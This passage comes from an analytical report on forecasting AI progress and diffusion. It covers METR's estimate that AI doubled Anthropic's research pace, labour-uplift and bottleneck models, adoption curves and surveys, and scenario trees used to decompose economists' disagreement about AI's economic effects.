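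There are still reasons to take METR's judgement seriously. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the team, who turned it down, and had a colleague without this conflict review that person's work. But METR depends on companies for access, and it admits that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions. The published scores are fair evidence that progress sped up, while the 80% figure is an expert opinion.

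The result also bears on Anthropic's safety policy, which commits the company to a threshold for progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI helped much, if AI is the plausible cause. In August the company said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. With uncertainty running from 1.3 to 3, nobody can tell whether the true figure is just above or just below 2.

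### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more in three steps:

1. Capabilities depend on better software and on more training compute, and only the software has sped up. If each used to provide half of the progress, software now has to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If software provided two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times, since the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.
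2. Better software takes labour and experiments. Cotra treats them as equally important, which means setting λ to 0.5 in the formula above. Software progress then grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. Labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Suppose software is now 1.5 times as good as the old trend would have made it, and that β equals λ. The labour needed is then 1.5 times larger again, or about 6 to 14 times the old amount.

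Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold labour uplift, with wide uncertainty, and compares it to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. This is a larger uplift than giving each researcher a team of ten would provide, because ten people working together don't get ten times as much done.

The second step matters most. If labour and experiments are not equally important, a software speed-up of 2.5 times requires a very different uplift:

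| Importance of labour (λ) | Labour uplift needed, before step 3 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 times |
| 0.5 | 6 times |
| 0.7 | 4 times |

Cotra points out that tenfold is close to the figure Anthropic's staff report, about twelvefold. But the staff figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Both numbers could be wrong by a factor of two or more, so their agreement is only mildly reassuring.

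Running the calculation backwards shows what happens if the staff exaggerate. These figures leave out the third step, so they are a little high:

| True labour uplift | Overall progress compared with no AI help |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 to 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
| 12 times | 2.2 to 2.6 times |

Even if the staff overstate their uplift threefold, AI would still speed up progress by at least 50%. A large error in the polls leads to a much smaller error in the estimate of overall progress.

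Cotra expects the uplift to keep growing as models improve. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but whether it compounds depends on the bottlenecks.

### Not enough computing power for experiments

AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment may still occupy thousands of chips for days. Suppose a project needs four days of human work and six days of computing. If AI does the human work ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 days instead of ten. Even if AI does it instantly, the project still takes six days, so progress can be at most 1.67 times as fast.

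METR's estimate is hard to reconcile with a ceiling that low. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling driven by extra labour rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck view, which some economists hold. If a shortage of computing power made labour nearly useless, speeding up the labour wouldn't have helped much. The argument depends on METR's judgement that AI caused most of the doubling.

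AI labour can also help researchers learn more from their experiments. With more time, they can plan tests more carefully, stop failing runs early and try ideas on small models first. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now try far more of them.

Davidson still thinks computing power could become a bottleneck later, and has always found this the most plausible version of the objection. There may be a limit to how well anyone can plan an experiment. Some methods may also work only in very large models, in which case small tests can't find them and progress has to wait for more chips. A forecaster who relies on the formula with λ and 1−λ will miss a bottleneck of this kind, because in that formula each doubling of labour helps by the same proportion, however abundant labour becomes.

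Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is some evidence against a near-term limit, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Researchers can make each discovery only once. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains they have already made: removing duplicated text from training data, and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of training data. Naam argues that even maintaining the present pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

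Nobody in this debate denies that ideas get harder to find. The disagreement is about whether β is larger or smaller than λ, and METR's study gives only indirect evidence. Davidson divides the feedback into three stages and asks how much each one should change:

| Stage | Davidson's view after METR's study |
|---|---|
| More capable AI supplies more research labour | Much stronger than previously thought |
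| More labour produces more total research effort | Somewhat stronger, but computing power could still become a bottleneck |
| More research effort produces more capable AI | A little stronger |

The harder ideas concern the last stage, about which Davidson learned least. Davidson moved strongly towards expecting fully automated AI research early, but only moderately towards expecting runaway growth afterwards, which "still could go either way". Even without runaway growth, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

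### Judgement about what to try

An AI system that programs very well but chooses poor experiments wastes computing power. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". METR's tests of judgement suggest the same.

This leaves people to do the remaining tasks, but they can still get a lot done. If AI takes over half of the tasks, researchers can give all their time to the other half. Tadepalli's model has a formula for the most research that people could then do, even with unlimited computing power to run AI:

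maximum research compared with people alone = 1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ describes how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. Tadepalli uses 0.61 for σ. The maximum uplift is then 1.8 times when AI can do 20% of the tasks, about 6 times at 50%, and ten times at 59%. If this is right, AI could provide the tenfold uplift that Cotra infers even if it lacks good judgement about research, as long as it can do about three-fifths of the tasks and people spend their time on the rest.

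The objection is stronger against continued acceleration. Once people spend all their time choosing what to try, further progress in programming adds little. For research to keep accelerating, AI must keep taking over a larger share of the remaining tasks, including those that need judgement. Tadepalli's estimate of a high return for capability depends on AI doing so. The estimate comes from METR's time horizons, which measure tasks with checkable answers, so it is probably too optimistic about tasks that need judgement.

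### People misjudge how much AI helps them

Much of the direct evidence on labour uplift comes from researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, and people are bad at estimating this. METR (2026) found that in early 2025, open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. In a later round, AI appeared to cut the time by 18% for programmers from the original group and by 4% for new recruits, but both intervals included zero. METR thinks this round understated the gains. Some programmers reported very large gains, but METR had already found such reports unreliable.

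Even an accurate report of how much AI speeds up tasks can overstate how much useful work it adds. Suppose AI takes an hour to build a chart that would have taken a researcher ten. The task went ten times faster, but if the researcher would never have spent ten hours on it, the company has gained much less than nine hours of useful work. METR (2026) therefore asked people separately about speed and about the value of what they produced.

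Anthropic's surveys have drawn the same criticism. After the company reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what question the staff had been given and how long they had spent answering it. METR (2026) considered an earlier Anthropic survey too small and too loosely worded to provide much evidence.

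Counting output avoids some of these problems. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies an uplift of more than two from coding tools alone, if each line is as useful as before. If researchers used to spend half their time programming, and every project still needs the same amount of other work, even instant programming could only double the number of projects, and therefore the amount of code. An eightfold rise means either that researchers now use code to replace some of their other work, or that much of the new code is less useful. One reader of Kwa favoured the second explanation because he or she had found that AI let people test more product ideas but didn't make them find good ones more often.

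Doubts about self-reports are a good reason to distrust the twelvefold figure. METR's estimate that progress has doubled is based largely on test scores, so these doubts affect it much less. But they weaken the case that AI caused the doubling, because the staff's reports are among the few pieces of public evidence that it did.

### What each side should expect next

Both sides can accept METR's main estimate, so data from the next year or two will be more useful than further argument about the data so far. Another doubling of labour uplift, from 10 to 20 times, should make software improve about 40% faster if labour is as important as experiments, but hardly any faster if computing power has become the bottleneck.

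| Measurement | If the feedback is strong | If bottlenecks take hold |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress at Anthropic | Rises well above twice the old rate | Stays near twice the old rate, or falls |
| Labour uplift and progress | Rise together | Uplift keeps rising but progress doesn't |
| Other companies | Speed up in the same way as their AI reaches the same level | Speed up less, or only when they buy more chips |
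| Work that people still do | Shrinks to include few choices about research | Consists mostly of choosing what to try |
| Gains from the same computing power | Keep growing faster | Level off until more chips arrive |

A return to the old pace would suggest that AI had not caused most of the doubling. A steady pace of two to three times the old one would fit Davidson's middle case, in which automated research is fast but doesn't keep accelerating.

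Information on the last row would reduce uncertainty the most. In Tadepalli's model, knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about runaway growth, nearly twice as much as knowing everything else. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, but the company redacted them, along with other figures.

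## Estimating how fast a capability will spread

Faster research inside an AI company doesn't change how a hospital or an accounting firm works until people there use the results. "Spread" can mean any of five changes, which happen at different times:

- Release: the developer lets people outside the company use the capability.
- Users: people try it and keep using it.
- Work hours: people use it for a larger share of their work.
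- Reorganisation: employers change jobs, procedures and buildings to take advantage of it.
- Output: the economy produces more, or produces the same amount with less work.

A capability can have spread widely by one measure and barely begun to spread by another. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* uses a single survey of American workers to give three measures for generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

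| | Second half of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of work hours saved, by workers' own estimates | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Two workers in five now use AI in a given week, but the time saved, averaged over all workers, is less than an hour of a 40-hour week. As a share of the hours workers spent using AI, the time saved fell from 39% in 2024 to 35% in 2026, although the models had improved enormously. Total savings therefore grew only because workers used AI more. The share may have fallen because newer users have jobs that AI suits less well, and people are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them.

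### The adoption curve

Forecasters often describe spread with an S-shaped curve, the same logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to time horizons:

N(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here N is the amount of use at time t, K is its final level, t₀ is the date when use reaches half of K, and r sets the speed. Early on, use grows by a factor of about e^r each year. Growth slows later because fewer people are left to start using the capability.

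The time it takes to go from 10% to 90% of final use depends only on r. When N is 10% of K, the bracket in the formula equals 10, so e^(−r(t − t₀)) = 9 and t = t₀ − ln 9 ÷ r. When N is 90% of K, the same steps give t = t₀ + ln 9 ÷ r. The difference is:

2 × ln 9 ÷ r ≈ 4.4 ÷ r

Suppose two capabilities have each reached 10% of their final use. The one with an r of 0.15 will take about 29 years to reach 90%, and the one with an r of 1.1 will take four.

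| Years from now | Slow case (r = 0.15) | Fast case (r = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 11% | 25% |
| 2 | 13% | 50% |
| 5 | 19% | 96% |
| 10 | 33% | Nearly 100% |
| 20 | 69% | Nearly 100% |
| 30 | 91% | Nearly 100% |

A forecaster can estimate r from two measurements, but only after choosing K. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, report that the share of American adults under 65 who use generative AI rose from 44.6% to 61.8% between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2026. The same rise is consistent with very different speeds:

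| Assumed final share of adults (K) | r | Time from 10% to 90% of final use |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 11 years |
| 80% | 0.57 | 8 years |
| 70% | 0.83 | 5 years |

A lower ceiling, K, means faster spread, because the same rise in use is a larger share of it. As with time horizons, forecasters can't determine the ceiling from early data, so they have to estimate it by asking who will probably never use the technology.

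The curve also describes one product with a fixed set of possible users. A much better model can raise K or start a new curve. A forecast based on chatbots that help people write may be of little use for predicting how fast AI that can do a whole job will spread.

### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, make the best-known argument for slow spread. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, so they do not mean its effects will be small. According to Prospect, they separate laboratory advances from products and from adoption, much as the RAND review does, so models could keep improving quickly while most fields took decades to change. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* give the same timescale for AI's transformative effects.

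One reason is safety. A faulty prediction can harm a patient, so a hospital has to test a system carefully before relying on it. Another is that organisations often have to change before they benefit much from a new technology, as factories did with electricity.

A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Many owners who switched to electricity only replaced the engine with a large electric motor. This brought modest gains, because the machines still had to stand where the shafts ran. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. That could require a new building, different skills and a lot of experimentation, and few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still worked. This helps explain why electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across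 American manufacturing.

Many workplaces seem to be at a similar early stage with AI. *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (Stockton) reports that in an early 2026 Gallup poll, only 21% said AI was transforming how work is done at their workplace. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in how they collaborate.

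Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, describe AI adoption as "widespread but shallow". They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which AI helped with. In four-fifths of occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI. But for every task, at most 70% of the people doing it used AI, and for most tasks fewer than 20% did.

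These results count against Patel's objection that slow diffusion is an excuse for missing capabilities, because some people already use AI for tasks that others do without it. In a St. Louis Fed column on the same research, the economists report that a common method of predicting AI use from job content implies that 61% of medical secretaries should use it, but only 16.8% do. Rules probably contribute to this gap, because medical secretaries work with sensitive records. Patel could reply that AI that helps with a task is very different from AI that replaces a worker. The survey can't test that claim, because its questions were only about help.

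Factory electrification is also just one case, and it required expensive equipment, whereas most offices can use AI through computers and internet connections they already have. The comparison fits work that an employer would have to reorganise to benefit from AI better than it fits work that one person can hand to a chatbot.

### The case for years

ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. 金融界's *OpenAI消费者产品负责人称，ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿、过去60天新增约2亿* (2026) reports that it had 1.2 billion by 2 November, after adding about 200 million in the previous 60 days. It had therefore added only about 100 million between February and early September. Someone who fitted an S-curve in August would probably have concluded that ChatGPT was approaching its ceiling.

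Even OpenAI misjudged how fast ChatGPT would spread. It had aimed to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but took at least seven months longer (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*).

Comparisons with earlier technologies depend on the start date chosen. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* puts Facebook's time to a billion users at eight and a half years, while BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) puts it at six. ChatGPT was faster by either figure. The six-year figure probably counts from 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public, rather than from its launch in 2004.

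*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) compares generative AI with older technologies, starting from the launch of each one's first mass-market product. Generative AI spread faster at work than the personal computer did, and faster overall than either the computer or the internet. But a personal computer was a large purchase, while anyone with a phone can try ChatGPT for free. In late 2024, 27% of employed people had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but only 10% used it every working day.

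Revenue is better evidence of heavy use, which customers pay for. Anthropic reportedly told investors that its revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). By 31 October its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*), 20% above the third quarter's annualized pace. DoNews reports that more than 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users now pay.

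Anthropic has also committed to spending $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing capacity. It expects to incur half of this by the end of 2030, or over $100 billion a year on average, which is more than its current annual revenue. This shows how confident the company is that use will keep growing quickly, but it doesn't show that use will do so. Amodei said this kind of bet could bankrupt a company that misjudged the pace by a year.

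Use might also deepen faster than it has so far. Bick and colleagues found that people who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, and that people whose jobs suited AI were more likely to use it outside work too. They suggest that learning to use AI takes effort at first, but that people then find other uses for it. If they are right, many of the people who started in 2026 will use AI more in 2027, even if the models don't improve.

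Capable AI could also help with its own adoption, by connecting itself to a firm's software, training the staff and planning new procedures. How much time this saves depends on which steps cause the delay. Suppose a hospital would need six years to adopt a diagnostic system, and a software company three years to adopt a programming system:

| Step | Hospital, without AI's help | Hospital, with it | Software company, without AI's help | Software company, with it |
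|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting systems and training staff | 2 years | 0.2 years | 2 years | 0.2 years |
| Planning new procedures | 1 year | 0.1 years | 1 year | 0.1 years |
| Trials with patients and official approval | 3 years | 3 years | None | None |
| Total | 6 years | 3.3 years | 3 years | 0.3 years |

In this invented example, AI does the first two steps ten times faster but can't shorten the course of patients' illnesses. The hospital takes twice as long as the software company without AI's help and eleven times as long with it. If AI can help deploy itself, it could therefore widen the relative differences between industries' adoption times, making a single date for "adoption" even less informative than it is now.

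### Finding out which measure each side is using

Three American surveys from the end of 2025 gave very different figures for how far AI had spread. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that about 18% of firms had adopted AI and about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The note's third figure, as reported by TechInformed, is that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

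If the firms that adopt AI are mostly large, a small share of firms can employ a large share of workers, but this can't explain the whole gap between surveys. In November 2025, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* weighted the Census Bureau's results by employment and got just 11%, compared with 78% in another survey that month. The Census Bureau had asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks. A firm whose staff used AI only to draft emails might answer no, and the person answering might not know whether colleagues use AI. The Federal Reserve note also says that some respondents may have given the answer they thought would look good.

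A fall in one survey is weak evidence that adoption has stalled if other surveys still show it rising. The Economist's estimate had recently fallen by a percentage point, which the magazine took as a sign of "surprisingly flimsy" demand. In the survey of workers, use for work rose from 37.4% to 40.7% in the same quarter and reached 45.2% by the spring of 2026 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*).

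Surveys of workers differ too, even when they all seem to measure the share who use AI:

- 55% had used it on the job for at least one of 11 tasks by March 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026).
- 45% used generative AI for their jobs in the spring of 2026, in Bick and colleagues' survey.
- 39% had used it for work in the past week, in the same survey.
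- 28% used it at least weekly, according to Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, who cites research by Gallup and two partners.

People who expect AI to spread fast tend to cite users and revenue, while those who expect it to spread slowly cite work hours, reorganisation and productivity. Amodei forecasts trillions of dollars in revenue within five years of very capable AI arriving, and Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that AI will take decades to spread. These forecasts could both be right, because two trillion dollars is less than 2% of the world's yearly output and could come largely from software, finance and research while hospitals and construction firms changed slowly.

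If all three forecast the same measures for the same year, such as the share of work hours that AI assists and the share of employers that have reorganised around it, we could see whether they disagree. A second set of forecasts, assuming a particular capability arrives in 2028, would show whether any disagreement is about the technology or about how fast organisations adapt to it.

### LEAP's forecast of work hours in 2030

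LEAP asked its panellists to forecast one of these measures, the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. Murphy and colleagues report in their original account of the panel that the median expert forecast 18% and the median member of the public 10%. The median expert gave a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. According to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, experts also forecast 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027, and a quarter of them expected more than 30% in 2030.

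The starting point needs care because it determines how large the forecast increase is. LEAP told panellists that the share had been 2%, which made 18% a ninefold increase. The 2% figure came from an early version of Bick, Blandin and Deming's research. Another version by Bick and colleagues gave a range of 1% to 5%, and a later one gave 1.6% to 6.6%. Murphy and colleagues took the midpoint of the last range, 4.1%, as the share in November 2024, which made the same 18% forecast a little over a fourfold increase.

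If LEAP had given 4.1% as the starting point, a panellist who expected the share to grow ninefold would have answered 37%, while one who thought 18% a sensible level for 2030 would still have answered 18%. Nobody knows how many panellists reasoned in each way, but the low starting point probably lowered the forecasts for the early dates, because the median forecast for 2025 was no higher than the actual share in 2024.

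By the spring of 2026 the share had risen to 6.3%. Three ways of extending the trend from November 2024 give these figures for the spring of 2030:

| Assumption | Share of work hours |
|---|---|
| The share rises by the same number of percentage points each year | 12% |
| It follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100% | 18% |
| It grows by the same percentage each year (33%) | 20% |

If the share kept growing at its recent rate, it would therefore reach the experts' median forecast. At that rate, it would pass 9% in about August 2027; the median expert gave a 75% chance that the share would reach that level by 2030. To reach 30% by the spring of 2030, the share would have to grow by about 48% a year.

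This makes 18% a reasonable forecast if AI remains a tool that people pick up gradually. It looks low if you expect AI to match top human experts before 2030, unless you also expect employers to be very slow to use it. The measure also works less well if AI becomes that capable, because jobs it takes over completely may have no human work hours left for it to assist.

The trend is more reliable than the level because the economists have asked similar questions each time. Estimates for 2024 ranged widely enough to include the 2026 figure. LEAP's rules also let a panel of experts choose a similar study to decide the outcome, and that study could give a very different number, as the surveys above show.

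### When only the developer has the model

A capability starts to spread inside the company that built it. Employees can use a new model while the company is still testing whether it is safe to sell. Running a model for a few thousand employees also takes far fewer chips than running it for a billion customers. A company may prefer to use its best model for research, and keeping the model private stops competitors from training their own models on its answers.

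Even if a company never changes its release policy, its internal models get further ahead of its public ones as progress speeds up. A six-month release delay covers less than one doubling of the time horizon if horizons double every seven months, but more than one and a half doublings if they double every 3.6 months.

A forecaster should give separate dates for when a capability first exists, when the public can use it, and when it is cheap enough for ordinary work. The third date can come long after the second. For example, a system that costs $5,000 an hour to run may be on sale for years before its price falls enough for an accounting firm to use it.

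Outsiders may see few signs of the first date. In the fast scenario Cotra describes in Planned Obsolescence, physical technology hardly improves until AI is far beyond human ability, so adoption surveys and productivity figures might show nothing unusual until very late. Sarma and colleagues recommend that companies track how much of their own research AI does, because outsiders' estimates based on indirect signs would be much less reliable.

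### Risks that need little spread

Some risks depend on millions of people using a capability, but others need only one user:

| Risk | Who has to be using the capability | What to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI research speeds up beyond anyone's control | The staff of one leading company | Use inside AI companies |
| A system acts against its developer's wishes | The developer alone | The date when the capability first exists |
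| Criminals or a government attack computer networks | One well-funded group | The date when an attacker could buy, copy or steal the capability |
| People become emotionally dependent on chatbots | Millions of individuals | Number of users and how often they use it |
| Many people in an occupation lose their jobs | Employers across an industry | Work hours and reorganisation |

Cost is less of a barrier for the risks at the top of the table. A system that is too expensive for office work might still be worth running for a few days to break into a bank or design a better AI model. So slow adoption by ordinary firms is good evidence that jobs will change slowly, but hardly any evidence about the risk of an attack.

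Sarma and colleagues suggest timing policies in a similar way. Governments can adjust training and employment programmes as effects appear in the labour market, since AI could pass an accountancy test years before accountants need retraining. But they should base safety and security measures on what AI systems can do, because a power grid could need protection years before AI affects productivity figures.

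## Combining the answers and locating disagreement

A scenario tree combines the separate answers into one forecast. Each fork is a question, such as whether a capability will arrive by 2030, and each branch is a possible answer with a probability. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome, and multiplying the probabilities along the path gives the probability of that path. The overall forecast is the sum of the outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of its path.

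Suppose a forecaster wants to predict an economy's annual growth rate in the early 2030s. They think rapid AI progress has a 40% chance of happening and, if it does, that there is a 50% chance firms will adopt the new systems quickly.

| Path | Probability | Yearly growth | Probability × growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress, quick adoption | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Rapid progress, slow adoption | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% | 3% | 0.6% |
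| No rapid progress | 60% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Total | 100% | | 2.8% |

The paths must cover every possibility without overlapping, and each probability must be conditional on everything earlier on its path. The 50% for quick adoption, for example, applies only if progress is rapid. The tree remains useful once the total is known, because none of its paths leads to growth of 2.8%. A government that plans only for 2.8% will be unprepared for the one-in-five chance of 5%.

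### Finding where two people disagree

The two paths with rapid progress average 4% growth, so a simpler tree needs only two branches. Four people might fill it in like this:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if it happens | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 20% | 4% | 2% | 2.4% |
| Jon | 60% | 4% | 2% | 3.2% |
| Kim | 40% | 3% | 2% | 2.4% |
| Leo | 40% | 8% | 2% | 4.4% |

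Iris and Jon disagree only about AI, and they agree about how economies absorb new technology. Kim and Leo disagree only about the economy, so new test results for AI models can't settle their argument. Iris and Kim have the same overall forecast, but if rapid progress became certain, Iris would expect 4% growth and Kim only 3%.

Two people can locate their disagreement by replacing one part of one person's tree with the corresponding part of the other's and seeing how far the forecast moves. If Iris adopts Jon's probability, their forecasts match.

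The difference between two forecasts is harder to break down when people disagree about both a scenario's probability and its effect. Suppose Mia gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects 3% growth if it happens, while Ned gives it a 60% chance and expects 8%. Both expect 2% growth otherwise, so their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 5.6%. Adopting only Ned's probability raises Mia's forecast by 0.4 points, and adopting only his growth figure raises it by 1 point, but adopting both raises it by 3.4. The remaining 2 points come from combining the two changes. A scenario's probability affects the forecast only to the extent that the scenario changes the outcome, so someone who expects rapid progress to have little effect on growth can change their mind about its likelihood without changing their forecast much.

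### Economists' forecasts under three scenarios

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used a tree of this kind to study real forecasts of the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working in the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the invited experts finished it. The researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and continent to match the people they had invited.

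Respondents considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, much like those in LEAP's survey, for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person up to five days, and robot taxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, it is better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

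The scenarios describe capabilities rather than adoption, and AI has to be as cheap and reliable as people for a capability to count. Respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts would choose each scenario more often than the others, which avoids the confusion with vote shares in LEAP's first results. They then forecast economic outcomes overall and under each scenario. The economists' answers were:

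| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | |
| Median yearly growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Median yearly growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Median labour force participation, start of 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% |

The average economist therefore gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% chance. The figure was 62% for the AI experts, 55% for superforecasters and 59% for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

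The economists' forecast of 2.5% growth, compared with a recent average of 2.4%, is consistent with the large amount of AI progress they expect. In the tree, weighting each scenario's growth forecast for 2025–2029 by the scenario's probability gives 2.47%, almost exactly the overall forecast. This check is rough because it combines average probabilities with median growth rates. The economists thought moderate progress would add only 0.6 percentage points to growth compared with slow progress, and their most common reason was slow and uneven adoption. Even under rapid progress, the median economist expected generative AI to assist only 24% of work hours in 2030.

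Many people's answers were inconsistent. A person's overall forecast has to lie between their lowest and highest forecasts for the separate scenarios, and Karger and colleagues dropped answers that broke this rule. For growth to 2030, they dropped the answers of 106 of the 401 members of the public but only three of the 69 economists. However, they had given the economists a chance to correct their answers.

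Labour force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The median economist expected it to fall to 58.3% by 2050 overall, and to 55% under rapid progress. Much of this fall would come from an ageing population, so Karger and colleagues estimated AI's contribution by comparing two branches of the tree. The median forecast for 2050 was 59.2% under slow progress, 4.2 points higher than under rapid progress. In a population of 270 million, that is about 11 million people, which they rounded down to 10 million because the calculation is approximate.

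The AI experts expected larger effects, forecasting growth of 5.3% a year in the late 2040s under rapid progress. No group's median was close to the 30% a year that some economic models produce.

### Separating disagreement from uncertainty

Karger and colleagues then asked whether the forecasts varied mainly because people disagreed about AI or because they disagreed about its effects. They used variance, a measure of spread equal to the average squared distance from the mean, and worked in four steps:

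1. They fitted a probability distribution to each person's forecasts, using the person's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. They did this for the overall forecast and for the rapid scenario.
2. They calculated what each person must expect if progress is not rapid, treating the slow and moderate scenarios as one.
3. They pooled everyone's distributions.
4. They divided the variance of the pooled distribution into four parts.

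For the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, the parts were:

| | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| About growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| About which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 0.3% |

More than four-fifths of the variance is uncertainty that individual economists report. Nearly all of the disagreement between economists is about growth within a scenario. The bottom row totals 5.2% of the variance, most of which is individual economists being unsure which scenario will happen. Only 0.3% of the variance is disagreement between them about that. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a summary of the study that wrongly attributes the whole 5.2% to disagreement about AI capabilities.

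The pattern is the same for other forecasts:

| Economists' forecast | Disagreement about effects | Disagreement about pace |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Growth, 2050 | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 39.7% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about pace accounted for no more than 0.8% of the variance for any outcome in any group. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how soon it will exist.

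The formula for the smallest part helps explain the result:

disagreement about pace = variance of p × D²

Here p is each person's probability of rapid progress, and D is how much higher average growth is under rapid progress than otherwise. The published figures imply that D is about 1 percentage point, and that the economists' probabilities typically differ from their average by about 8 points. An economist whose probability is 8 points above the average would therefore forecast only about 0.08 points more growth. By comparison, the economists' growth forecasts within a scenario typically differ from the average by 0.6 points.

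Because the formula squares D, the result depends heavily on how large an effect people expect. In an example from the study's appendix, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens, while another gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth. D is then more than 5 points, and disagreement about pace accounts for 11% of the variance, compared with 3% for disagreement about effects. The economists could disagree about pace without much effect on their forecasts because most expected even rapid progress to add little growth.

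### Cunningham's opposite view

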